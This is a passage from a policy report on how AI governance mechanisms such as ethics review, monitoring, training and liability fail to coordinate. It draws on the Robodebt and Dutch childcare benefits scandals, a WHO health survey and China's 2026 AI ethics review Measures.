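Part of the increase occurs because the flaw makes each mechanism fail more often. Review, for example, now fails 52% of the time instead of 40%. To isolate the effect of failing together, suppose each mechanism keeps its original average failure rate, but the shared flaw accounts for 20 percentage points of it. In the 80% of cases without the flaw, the four would then fail with probabilities 0.25, 0.375, 0.75 and 0.5. The harm would occur in about 22.8% of all cases, so most of the increase comes from the mechanisms failing together.

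A shared flaw also limits what better mechanisms can achieve. If the company halved monitoring's failure rate to 0.25, the risk would fall only from 27.7% to 23.8%. If it instead halved the frequency of the shared flaw to 10%, the risk would fall to 18.6%. If the flaw's frequency stayed at 20%, adding more mechanisms that used the same faulty file could not bring the risk below 20%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe two extremes, in which techniques meant to make AI models safe either fail independently or always fail together. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one of ten billion cases at the first extreme, but in 10% of cases at the second. Governance mechanisms such as courts and committees are probably more varied than these techniques, but they can still depend on the same evidence.

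AI may be a growing source of shared flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar AI models write software, defend it and test it, they tend to miss the same faults. It cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, using 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions had substantial failures in common. A company that used one language model to draft its risk file, summarise it for reviewers and read its monitoring logs could have the same problem, even if a different department handled each task.

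### What each mechanism needs from the others

Mechanisms also fail when they never exchange information. NTIA's accountability chain runs from information to consequences, but Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adds a further step, in which the developer updates the system. Kun quotes a study of a video surveillance project in which an ethics board's questions went back to the project team between meetings and on to future projects.

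The risks that reviewers identify should determine what monitors look for. Suppose reviewers warn that the chatbot may recommend dangerous doses to people with kidney disease. These patients account for 1% of its conversations, and the advice is dangerous in 2% of those. A monitor who never saw the warning and checks 200 conversations at random has about a 4% chance of finding a dangerous answer. A monitor who saw it can check 200 conversations with kidney patients instead, which costs about the same and raises the chance to 98%.

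Committees, in turn, should reopen reviews after incidents. If the chatbot causes a patient at one clinic to overdose, the committee that approved it should reconsider, and so should committees at other clinics. Otherwise a second clinic may approve the same chatbot a month later based on the original tests. Reviewers who never hear about incidents also cannot learn which of their predictions were wrong, so they may keep asking about unlikely harms and overlook common ones.

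Trainers need incident reports for similar reasons. A nurse who has learned to look for invented drug names may not notice a misplaced decimal point in the dose of a real drug. If that error causes an overdose and the clinic does not update its course, staff will still be taught to look only for invented names.

Courts need records from the other three mechanisms. A patient's lawyer could use the ethics review to show that the company knew about a risk, the monitoring logs to show what the chatbot recommended, and the training records to show whether staff knew how to check it. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes assigning liability according to how a person and an AI system planned an action together, and finds that this works best where courts can reconstruct the interaction. Where that evidence is genuinely unavailable, it considers strict liability better for compensating victims. A careful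 company with missing records could therefore lose its best defence, which is that it took care.

Judgments should also reach reviewers, monitors and trainers, who can use them to decide what counts as reasonable care. This may not happen if a settlement is confidential, or if an organisation pays one claimant and changes nothing. For example, the Australian government kept raising automated welfare debts under its Robodebt scheme after tribunal members had ruled against them.

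### How mechanisms can undermine each other

Even when information could move between mechanisms, people may have reasons to suppress it. A risk assessment that helps reviewers also helps anyone who later sues, because it proves that the company knew about the danger. Company lawyers may therefore prefer that staff not put the risks in writing.

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) conducted more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with computer break-ins. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend security improvements, and increasingly told them not to write a final report. One lawyer worried that a client might adopt only three of nine written recommendations and then suffer another break-in that one of the other six would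 have prevented. Lawyers also routinely refused to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police.

Court decisions seem to have made this worse. In 2019, hackers stole data on 100 million customers of the bank Capital One, and a federal court later ordered the bank to share its investigators' report with the people suing it. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) says that lawyers responded by restricting written reports further. The order helped the people suing Capital One, but it may have left less evidence for later claimants.

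Many of the lawyers thought spoken advice was good enough. Most of the investigators disagreed, because staff leave, technical instructions are hard to remember, and an IT department without a written recommendation struggles to persuade managers to pay for improvements. Investigators also noted that investigations with favourable findings were more likely to produce a report, so companies kept the poorest records of the incidents they most needed to learn from.

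The evidence is weaker for assessments companies do before anything goes wrong, the closest equivalent to ethics review. Several lawyers said they toned these down, and one removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language". But most interviewees thought that fear of lawsuits rarely stopped companies from doing the assessments, because preventing a break-in was worth far more than avoiding an awkward document. If AI companies behave similarly, liability is more likely to make their risk assessments bland than to eliminate them, though a bland assessment could still mislead a committee that took it at face value.

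Review can weaken liability in turn. If the law treats approval as a complete defence, a company has little reason to do more than the reviewers ask, and it may look for the least demanding reviewers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted a strong version of this defence, blocking many state-law claims over medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration has approved through its most rigorous process. The agency's scientists examine these devices in detail, but a defence based on approval by a company's own ethics committee would protect products that had received much less scrutiny.

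Adding mechanisms can also make everyone less careful. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) quotes a common criticism of layered controls in banks, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Suppose reviewers relax because auditors will check the chatbot later, and auditors relax because reviewers have approved it. If each now fails 70% of the time, both fail in 49% of cases, compared with 40% for a careful review alone.

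### Proposed remedies

#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions, such as complying with a safety standard. This kind of safe harbour would give companies a clear target, which is attractive when courts are unpredictable, and a reason to submit to review.

The earlier example shows the danger of making compliance a complete defence. With unpredictable courts and no safety rule, the company spends 2 million on tests, and injured patients have a 55% chance of winning in court. If the law instead requires that spending and makes compliance a complete defence, the company spends the same amount, but injured patients get nothing. To get the company to spend 3 million, the regulator would have to require that amount, and it may not know enough to choose the figure. A more cautious rule would reduce damages for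 companies that comply, or let claimants overcome the defence by showing that the company hid a risk from its reviewers.

A different kind of safe harbour would protect candour. Schwarcz and colleagues propose making a company's investigation of a break-in confidential, whether or not a lawyer directs it, while requiring the company to disclose specific technical evidence and analysis. Under such a rule, an AI company's staff could write frank recommendations after an incident, but the company would still have to hand over the chatbot's answers and test results. Companies might move damaging facts into the confidential part, so the proposal depends on how precisely the law defines what they must disclose and whether a regulator can check.

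#### Three lines of defence

Coordination is easier within a company, because its directors can decide who reports to whom. The "three lines of defence" model, which is common in finance, divides responsibility for risk among three groups, and Schuett suggests how AI companies could use it. The first line is the managers who develop a product and handle its risks. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise those managers and challenge their decisions. The third is internal auditors, who are independent of management, check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

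For the medical chatbot, the product manager would arrange the dosage tests, a risk specialist would ask why the tests left out kidney patients, and an auditor would check whether anyone had acted on the question. Giving each person a specific job should make them less likely to assume that somebody else is checking.

In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the three-line model said their organisation used it. Big technology companies and AI laboratories did not appear to have adopted it when Schuett was writing. The White House Accord of September 2026 has a similar structure but adds an external auditor. Critics of the model had already proposed a fourth line made up of external auditors and government supervisors.

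Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk, and its popularity is not evidence that it does. There is some evidence for internal audit by itself. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. But an audit can lower perceived risk just by reassuring people.

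Critics also say that the managers in the first line often put profit ahead of safety, and that risk specialists may lack independence or expertise. As with the risk file, the specialists may not realise that they see only what the product managers choose to show them. Schuett thinks these faults are reasons to implement the model better, not to abandon it. Even when run well, the model coordinates only the company's own staff, not the patients, courts and outside committees.

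#### A lead regulator

One public body could coordinate the mechanisms that operate outside a company. It could receive every serious incident report, tell review committees which approvals to reconsider, and publish court decisions. A clinic would know where to report an overdose, and no agency could assume that another was handling it. Schuett and colleagues describe regulators as short of expertise, and a single body could bring scarce specialists together.

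However, a body that covers all AI may know less about medicines than a health regulator and less about hiring than an employment agency. Its mistakes could also affect everyone who relies on it, whereas if several agencies examine a system separately, one may notice what the others miss. A compromise would be to make one body responsible for passing on information and let the specialised agencies make the decisions, though they could then ignore what it sent them.

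#### Shared registers

A shared register could provide the same information without giving one agency so much power. Each AI system would have an entry listing its current version, the conditions reviewers had set, audit results, and any incidents. A second clinic considering the chatbot could read about the overdose at the first clinic, and an auditor could check whether the developer had met the reviewers' conditions.

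Companies would object that the register exposed trade secrets or revealed weaknesses to attackers. Restricting access to some fields would partly address this, but fear of lawsuits is harder to deal with. If claimants can use every entry, companies may describe an overdose as "unexpected output", but if claimants can use none, the register will not help courts.

A register can also spread errors. If developers write the entries and everyone else relies on them, a wrong entry would mislead them all, as the faulty risk file did in the earlier calculation, but it would reach more people. Reviewers, auditors and regulators should therefore share their findings but collect at least some of their evidence separately. For example, an auditor who reads that a chatbot passed its dosage tests could still run a separate test by asking it two hundred questions about kidney patients.

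## Cases and surveys of mechanisms that failed to connect

An auditor who finds a dangerous flaw still has to reach someone able and willing to stop the system. In Australia and the Netherlands, lawyers and caseworkers identified serious faults in automated welfare programmes years before their governments acted. Official inquiries later traced who had known and whom they had told.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

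Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government compared welfare recipients' files with their tax records and demanded money from people it believed it had overpaid. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple automated arithmetic, not machine learning. It recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to the broadcaster SBS. A Royal Commission, the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* condenses the findings.

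#### Income averaging

The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records gave only annual income. Where the government had no other figures, the scheme spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $100. A student has no job for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims the benefit, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 and claims nothing. The student has received the right amount and owes nothing.

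The student's income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50. The scheme would therefore calculate an overpayment of $450 in each of the first 13 fortnights and demand 13 × 450 = $5,850.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight. As the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy points out, it fails for people with uneven incomes, particularly students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was reliable. Under the later versions of the scheme, they used it in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations.

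Recipients could correct the figures by supplying details of their fortnightly pay. But in a 2015 pilot, about 60% did not respond when the government tried to contact them, far more than it had assumed.

#### Warnings before the launch

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and law, and the Department of Human Services paid the benefits and ran the scheme. Legal review and testing both revealed the scheme's central fault in 2014, before it began. Lawyers at Social Services advised that debts based on averaging might not comply with the legislation, and an analysis by Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand.

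In January 2015 the policy department told the payments department that the plan would require new legislation. A manager in the payments department sent the policy department's objections to two colleagues, marked "DO NOT FORWARD", and then removed the references to averaging and new legislation from a draft brief for the minister. The policy department got the need for legislation back into the version the minister signed, but the proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March stated that the government would not change how it assessed income. The Royal Commission concluded that this statement was likely to mislead ministers who had not followed the plan's development.

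Those ministers had little chance to discover the problem through the cabinet process. The policy department usually shared legal advice only when asked, and the budget rules did not require it to attach the 2014 advice to the proposal.

Officials also drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the payments department, but a manager decided not to send it. The Royal Commission could not establish whether the department head had heard the results in conversation or whether staff had been afraid to deliver bad news.

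#### Warnings after the launch

Staff who handled the debts noticed the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with a supervisor, a help desk and more senior managers, then emailed the head of the department in January 2017. The Royal Commission found that the department head failed to engage with the contents of the email. Other employees said they were inadequately trained and afraid of giving recipients wrong advice. Better training might have helped them deal with distressed callers, but the averaging would still have been unlawful.

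On 8 March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish first-level welfare rulings, so other recipients could not cite this one, and the department did not mention it to tribunal members hearing similar cases.

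The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, was examining the scheme at the same time. When the Ombudsman's office asked the policy department for its legal advice on averaging, the department's first reply left out the 2014 advice. According to the *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), a senior official intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman by omitting it. After a further request, the policy department sent the 2014 advice with a newer, more favourable opinion, and falsely claimed that the payments department had adjusted the process in response to the policy department's concerns.

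Louise Macleod, a former senior official in the Ombudsman's office, told the Royal Commission that the office would have publicly called for the robodebt scheme's abolition if it had received the 2014 legal advice, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). She was judging in hindsight, and the office could have compelled the departments to explain the gaps in their answers or sought its own legal advice. It did neither, and its 2017 report left the question of legality open. The Royal Commission found that this gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Both departments later cited the report in the scheme's defence.

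Several other checks also came to nothing.

| Who was checking | What they had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants from PwC, 2017 | An almost finished report on the scheme's deficiencies | The head of the payments department decided they should not deliver it |
| The government's legal coordination office, 2017 | A suspicion that the scheme raised a significant legal issue | The payments department's chief lawyer denied it, and nobody recorded the conversation |
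| The privacy regulator | Power to open a full investigation | It chose three narrow assessments, in which it could not compel the department to hand over documents |
| An outside law firm, 2018 | A draft opinion on whether averaging was lawful | The policy department paid for the opinion but never had it finalised or briefed its minister |

#### How the scheme ended

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, succeeded where the official watchdogs had failed. Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, and Amato challenged hers in June. The government tried to keep the court from ruling on averaging in either case. Its own lawyers had advised in March that Masterton had good prospects and that the government should seek a more senior opinion. The government took five months to request one from the Solicitor-General, who delivered it on 24 September.

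The minister learned of this opinion five weeks later, on 29 October. Barristers had meanwhile advised that the government had no properly arguable defence against Amato. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. This was about five years after its lawyers had first questioned the practice.

The government expected the scheme to save A$4.77 billion. The Royal Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme.

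#### Compensation and individual responsibility

Recipients began a class action on the day of the minister's announcement. They settled in 2021 and received about A$112 million the following year. SBS notes that this settlement did not account for information the Royal Commission later uncovered. The recipients' lawyers appealed, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a new agreement for the government to pay another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

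That brings the total to A$587 million, more than five times the original amount. The new money averages A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 registered claimants. Those who choose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, but individually assessed payments will not begin until mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme started.

Few individuals have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March, NACC (2026) announced that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four. It did not refer the two for prosecution. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions made during its investigation. Such protections can help an inquiry establish what happened,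 but they also limit the evidence prosecutors can use.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and can reclaim it later. During the 2010s it treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded a whole year's allowance back over a small mistake or a missing document.

Unlike Robodebt, this programme used machine learning. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and found that the officials reviewing these applications received no explanation of the high scores.

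In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted wrongly towards about 300 families and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman also recommended compensation for families in the same case, but the authority did not start paying until more than two years later.

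Dutch courts gave parents less help than the Australian tribunal gave some Robodebt recipients. Parents could bring a case, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the authority's view that the law required it to reclaim the full allowance even for small shortfalls.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned the following month. The state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, but it was still processing claims in 2025. Palmen later became the junior minister responsible for redress.

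The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority twice after the government had fallen. The first fine, in December 2021, was €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The second, in April 2022, was €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Part of the second fine penalised the tax authority for waiting more than a year before asking its own data protection officer about the list's risks.

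### Failures of coordination and failures of will

Better communication would have prevented only some of these failures. One was the Australian tribunal's failure to publish its rulings, a fairly pure case of poor coordination. If the tribunal had put the March 2017 ruling online, other recipients could have cited it and journalists could have asked why the department had not appealed, even if the tribunal's members had been no braver or more sympathetic.

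Taylor's email and Palmen's memo are different cases, because both reached people who could have acted or passed the warning on. A better reporting form or a shared database would have delivered the same warnings to the same managers. Taylor and Palmen needed protection from retaliation and someone else to report to who had no stake in the programme's success.

The Ombudsman's investigation involved both kinds of failure. The Ombudsman did not receive the information because officials chose to withhold it, and a channel that depends on goodwill is most likely to fail when the information is most damaging. The Royal Commission also found that the head of the payments department stopped staff from answering a request for legal advice in January 2017, out of concern that the Ombudsman might discover the scheme was unlawful. Lawyers in cybersecurity discourage written reports for a similar reason.

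The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of which address either poor coordination or unwilling officials. To improve coordination, it wanted departments to attach relevant legal advice to budget proposals, the tribunal's successor to publish significant welfare rulings, and officials to record their reasons whenever they left legal advice in draft. To deal with unwilling officials, it proposed a legal duty on department heads to assist the Ombudsman, stronger powers for the Ombudsman's investigators, and disciplinary findings against former officials. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

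Services Australia says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, by the government's count, at least in principle in November 2023. The NACC says the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman are now in place. These changes have not yet been tested in a situation like Robodebt, where a government badly wants savings that its lawyers say would be unlawful. The Royal Commissioner warned that lasting improvement would depend on the will of the government of the day.

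Fines and compensation also deter government agencies less than they deter companies. Taxpayers, not the officials who designed Robodebt, will pay the A$475 million, and the Dutch fines moved money from one part of the state to another. A company's shareholders would have borne the loss, which would have given them a reason to replace its managers.

### What two failures cannot prove

Both programmes are well documented because they failed so badly, and programmes that work are not investigated by a Royal Commission. The two cases are therefore poor evidence of how often badly coordinated mechanisms lead to disaster.

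If poor coordination between mechanisms is common, one would expect to find it in both Robodebt and the Dutch case even if it caused neither. Suppose a country has 100 automated programmes, 90 of which have poorly coordinated mechanisms, and ten of the 100 end in scandal. If coordination made no difference, about nine of the ten scandals would still involve poor coordination. An investigator who picked two of those ten at random would find it in both with a probability of 9/10 × 8/9, or 80%.

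The sequence of events within each case is better evidence. The Australian minister ended the use of averaging as the sole basis for debts three weeks after learning of the Solicitor-General's opinion. This suggests that authoritative advice could have an effect once it reached the right person. But the minister also faced two court cases that the government expected to lose. Without that pressure, the same advice might have achieved less in 2015.

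Both programmes also recovered welfare payments for governments that wanted to look tough on fraud, and a hospital or a software company would face different pressures. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it shows little about the added difficulty of checking an opaque model. It does show that a faulty method can stay in use even when it is simple enough to check by hand and staff have found that it is wrong.

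Amsterdam's leaders, by contrast, received test results for a model called Smart Check and abandoned it before the city used it widely. The city had developed the model to select welfare applications for investigation. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed what happened. In tests, an early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers corrected this, but when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, new biases appeared, and there was little sign that it outperformed caseworkers. A council representing welfare recipients had also objected to the project.

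The people who tested Smart Check could report to politicians who were prepared to abandon it. The city had also seen the childcare scandal, so its leaders had an unusually strong reason to be cautious. This success has the same weakness as evidence as the two failures, because all three cases were chosen for their outcomes, but it shows that a government can connect testing to a decision early enough to affect it.

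### Gaps in health care

Surveys avoid some of this selection problem because they include places where nothing has gone visibly wrong. For *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region*, Adib, Letchford and colleagues (2026) asked all 53 states in the World Health Organization's European Region, which extends into Central Asia, how they govern AI in health care. Fifty replied between June 2024 and March 2025.

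| What the state had | States (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Guidelines on the ethics of AI, for health or across sectors | 14 |
| A government agency that monitors the use of AI in health care | 12 |
| A policy on how affected people can complain about AI | 5 |
| Liability standards for AI, or guidance on applying existing ones | 4 |

These totals imply that at least ten of the 14 states with ethics guidelines had no liability standards or guidance, since only four states had either. At least nine of the 14 had no policy on complaints, and at least two had no monitoring agency. The true numbers are higher if some of the states with these mechanisms had no ethics guidelines.

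The guidelines were fairly general. Only four of the 14 states had written theirs specifically for health care, although 13 covered human well-being, safety and the public interest. Practical instructions were rarer still, with about 16% of all the states issuing guidance on building ethics into a system's design.

Another 13 states were setting up a monitoring agency, and 18 were drafting laws on overseeing AI in health care. Coordination may become harder as these agencies and laws are introduced. Of the 41 states that had or were developing a general AI strategy, 19 gave oversight to a single existing agency and 19 divided it among several. The survey does not show which arrangement works better.

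The survey counts mechanisms but does not measure how well they work together. A state may have a national agency that never contacts a hospital's ethics committee. A state without AI-specific liability guidance still has ordinary liability law, so an injured patient may be able to sue, though the outcome is less certain. Adib and colleagues acknowledge that states could interpret the survey's terms differently and that the answers depended on the expertise of the officials who supplied them.

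Research on the subject is similarly divided. Rebocho and colleagues reviewed 66 documents on health-care AI and found that, by their classification, only two dealt with audits, governance and continuous monitoring together. A hospital would find few studies that cover the whole process, from how an auditor's findings should reach the people who monitor a system to who should then decide whether to switch it off. Rebocho and colleagues recommend coordination between governance bodies. They searched only English-language literature and relied heavily on European official sources, so they may have missed useful models elsewhere.

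In poorer countries, the main obstacle can be a shortage of people to run the mechanisms. A rule that requires hospitals to report every AI incident to a regulator, for example, will achieve little if the regulator has nobody who can assess the reports. *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Baka, Krischer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 researchers and innovators working on health AI in 13 countries. It found that many developers and regulators lacked formal training in AI ethics and relied on foreign experts, which left oversight fragmented and reactive. The interviewees all came from projects with the same Canadian funder, so their experience may not be typical.

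## China's 2026 rules: four mechanisms in one regulation

In the WHO survey, most states with AI ethics guidelines had no liability standards to support them. China's government has tried to combine review, monitoring, training and penalties in one set of rules. On 20 March 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies adopted trial Measures on AI ethics review and services, and published them in early April. The official text appears in *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial English translation.

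The Measures apply to AI research, development and similar activities in mainland China that may put human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development at risk. They cover companies that fund their own research, which American research ethics boards often do not review. The rules apply more clearly to providers than to deployers, because an employer that buys a finished hiring tool may not be doing research or development.

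When the 2026 Measures don't cover an issue, general rules from 2023 apply, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The 2023 rules cover all of science, from animal experiments to brain implants, and since December 2023 they have required organisations doing sensitive AI research to set up ethics committees. The 2026 Measures add review criteria for AI, a more detailed application and a bigger role for outside service centres.

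### One project, step by step

Suppose a Chinese software company wants to develop a medical chatbot that adjusts patients' drug doses without a doctor's approval. The project's leader applies to the company's ethics committee with three sets of documents. The first is a plan covering the algorithm, data sources, tests, and intended uses and users. The second assesses the ethical risks and explains how the company will monitor them and respond to an emergency. The third is a signed promise to follow ethical and research-integrity requirements.

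The committee needs at least seven members under the 2023 rules, and at least five must attend the meeting. The 2026 Measures require it to include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. Two-thirds of those present must support a decision. Two members can do a simplified review of a project if its risks are no greater than those of daily life, but the case goes to a full meeting if either gives a negative opinion or they disagree.

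The members examine the project under six headings.

| Criterion | What they might ask about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Do the benefits to patients justify the risk of a wrong dose? |
| Fairness and justice | Does the training data include enough older patients? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Can a doctor override a dose? |
| Transparency and explainability | Will the company disclose how the chatbot works and its likely risks? |
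| Accountability and traceability | Will the logs show which version of the model chose a dose? |
| Privacy | How will the company protect medical records? |

These criteria are more specific than "AI should be fair", but they rely on words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" and set no thresholds. A committee reviewing a hiring tool would have to decide for itself whether a selection ratio of 0.70 was acceptable. Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics for the industrial and information technology sector, called for quantifiable technical indicators, as Zhu (2026) reports in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*.

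The committee normally has 30 days after accepting an application to approve the project, reject it, or ask for changes and review it again. The 2023 rules also allow approval with modifications, an option the 2026 text does not list. If committees follow the new list, they will see the revised plan before work starts instead of relying on the applicant's promise to change it. An applicant who disagrees with the decision has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee. Patients who might receive the wrong dose have no equivalent right to appeal an approval.

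The dosing chatbot would probably need another review by outside experts, because it makes decisions that affect health. The Measures require expert re-examination for the development of:

- human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

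The 2023 rules already included almost the same three entries in a list of seven, which also covered work such as altering human embryos. Provincial authorities organise the re-examination for most companies, while central state-owned enterprises apply to the relevant ministry.

Under the 2023 rules, the panel has at least five experts, none from the committee that first approved the project. They check whether the committee's opinion complies with the rules and whether its risk assessment is reasonable, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. The authorities have 30 days to reply, so the two reviews could take about 60 days even without an extension. In a public emergency, the company should normally have a decision within 72 hours.

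The panel can question the company's staff and committee members, but the rules do not require it to test the chatbot. The panel starts with the company's application and the committee's opinion of that application, so it may miss a hazard that the application leaves out.

The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. It normally has to review approved projects again at least every 12 months, or every six months for listed ones. A major change in the risks of a listed project also requires a new review and re-examination. The committee can suspend or terminate approved projects, so on paper it has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. Unlike conference reviewers, it also has influence after approval.

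### Monitoring, training and penalties

Follow-up reviews are the main form of monitoring in the Measures, but they are infrequent compared with how often software changes. If the company updated its chatbot every month, five or six new versions could appear between two reviews. The project's leader must report changes in ethical risk in the meantime, but may be reluctant to do so because a report could lead to a suspension. It is also unclear how long follow-up continues after a development project becomes a product on sale.

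The committee can ask about the chatbot's logs, but outside authorities see much less. Companies must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform, each within 30 days. By 31 March each year, they must report on the committee's work and the progress of listed projects. Companies do not have to register unlisted projects individually, so officials may not know about most of what a committee has approved.

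The 2023 rules require organisations to give staff regular ethics training and require committee members to attend courses on review. Applicants must describe the ethics training project participants have had. This connects training to approval more directly than the EU's AI literacy duty does, though attendance records do not show what anyone learned.

Organisations without a suitable committee can turn to a service centre, which local authorities or ministries may set up. These centres can review projects, train staff and give advice. They could help a start-up that cannot find seven suitable people for a committee, and ease the shortage of reviewers who understand AI.

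The Measures have no penalties of their own, as noted in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. Article 32 instead applies penalties from laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress, and from other rules. The data laws would more easily cover a company that leaked patients' records than one whose chatbot gave older patients worse advice without misusing any data.

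The 2023 rules name several punishable acts, including forging documents to obtain approval, starting work without approval, and going beyond what the committee approved. Committee members can face penalties for favouritism or neglect of duty. Most of the listed acts are breaches of procedure. A company could describe its chatbot honestly, obtain approval and then injure a patient without committing any of them.

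Liability is the weakest of the four mechanisms because the Measures create no right to compensation. The 2023 rules provide only that anyone who breaks them and causes damage must bear civil liability "according to law", so the injured patient has to rely on other Chinese legislation. The risk assessment, the committee's opinion and the logs could all help prove a claim, but neither set of rules entitles the patient to see them. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, by contrast, a court can order their disclosure.

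### Rules for coordinating the mechanisms

Several articles deal with how reviewers and regulators should work together. Each one addresses a real problem, and each could create another.

#### Waiving the second review

Some AI products in China already require registration, filing or administrative approval under rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes. Under Article 26, a listed project may skip expert re-examination if one of these procedures also covers ethics. The industry ministry's science and technology department explains in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) that this reduces the compliance burden on companies. It also prevents two authorities from giving a company conflicting instructions about the same risk.

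The corresponding waiver in the 2023 rules was narrower. It applied to measures "such as administrative examination and approval", and it included a reminder of the approving departments' duty to prevent ethical risks. The 2026 version adds registration and filing and leaves out the reminder. An official who processes a filing may look at ethics much less closely than five experts would.

The waiver is safe only if the other procedure examines ethics about as well as the expert panel would. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's committee misses 40% of serious faults. If the panel would miss half of those, 20% of serious faults get past both. If a filing replaces the panel and misses 90% of the faults that reach it, 36% get through. The waiver could also affect many of the projects on the list, because systems that can influence public opinion often use generative AI or recommendation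 algorithms.

#### Accepting another organisation's review

When several organisations work on one project, Article 18 lets them recognise each other's ethics reviews. If a hospital, a university and a software company developed the dosing chatbot together, they could avoid three applications and three sets of conditions.

But the partners could choose the most lenient committee, or one that lacks the relevant knowledge. A software company's committee, for example, may not know that many of the hospital's patients have kidney disease. The article also doesn't cover what happens if the committee that approved the project later suspends it. The other partners need to hear of the suspension and stop work too. Otherwise, the committee's monitoring won't apply to all the partners that relied on its approval.

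#### Sharing information between departments

The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinates ethics supervision across all of science, the industry ministry and other departments govern AI ethics, and each department and province supervises its own field or area. Article 30 requires the science ministry and the other departments to share the information that organisations register. This could keep a health regulator from overlooking a chatbot that another ministry already knows about.

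The arrangement resembles a shared register combined with specialised regulators, but the information is not shared widely enough. The article covers sharing between government departments, not with other companies' committees, courts or the public, so a second company developing a dosing chatbot might never learn why a committee had suspended the first one. The information also comes from the organisations under supervision, and a company could omit damaging information from its annual report. Article 31 partly addresses this by requiring companies and authorities to maintain channels for reporting violations.

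#### Separating review from re-examination

Article 11 forbids a service centre from both reviewing and re-examining the same project. Without this rule, a centre could approve the chatbot for the company and then confirm its own approval on behalf of the province.

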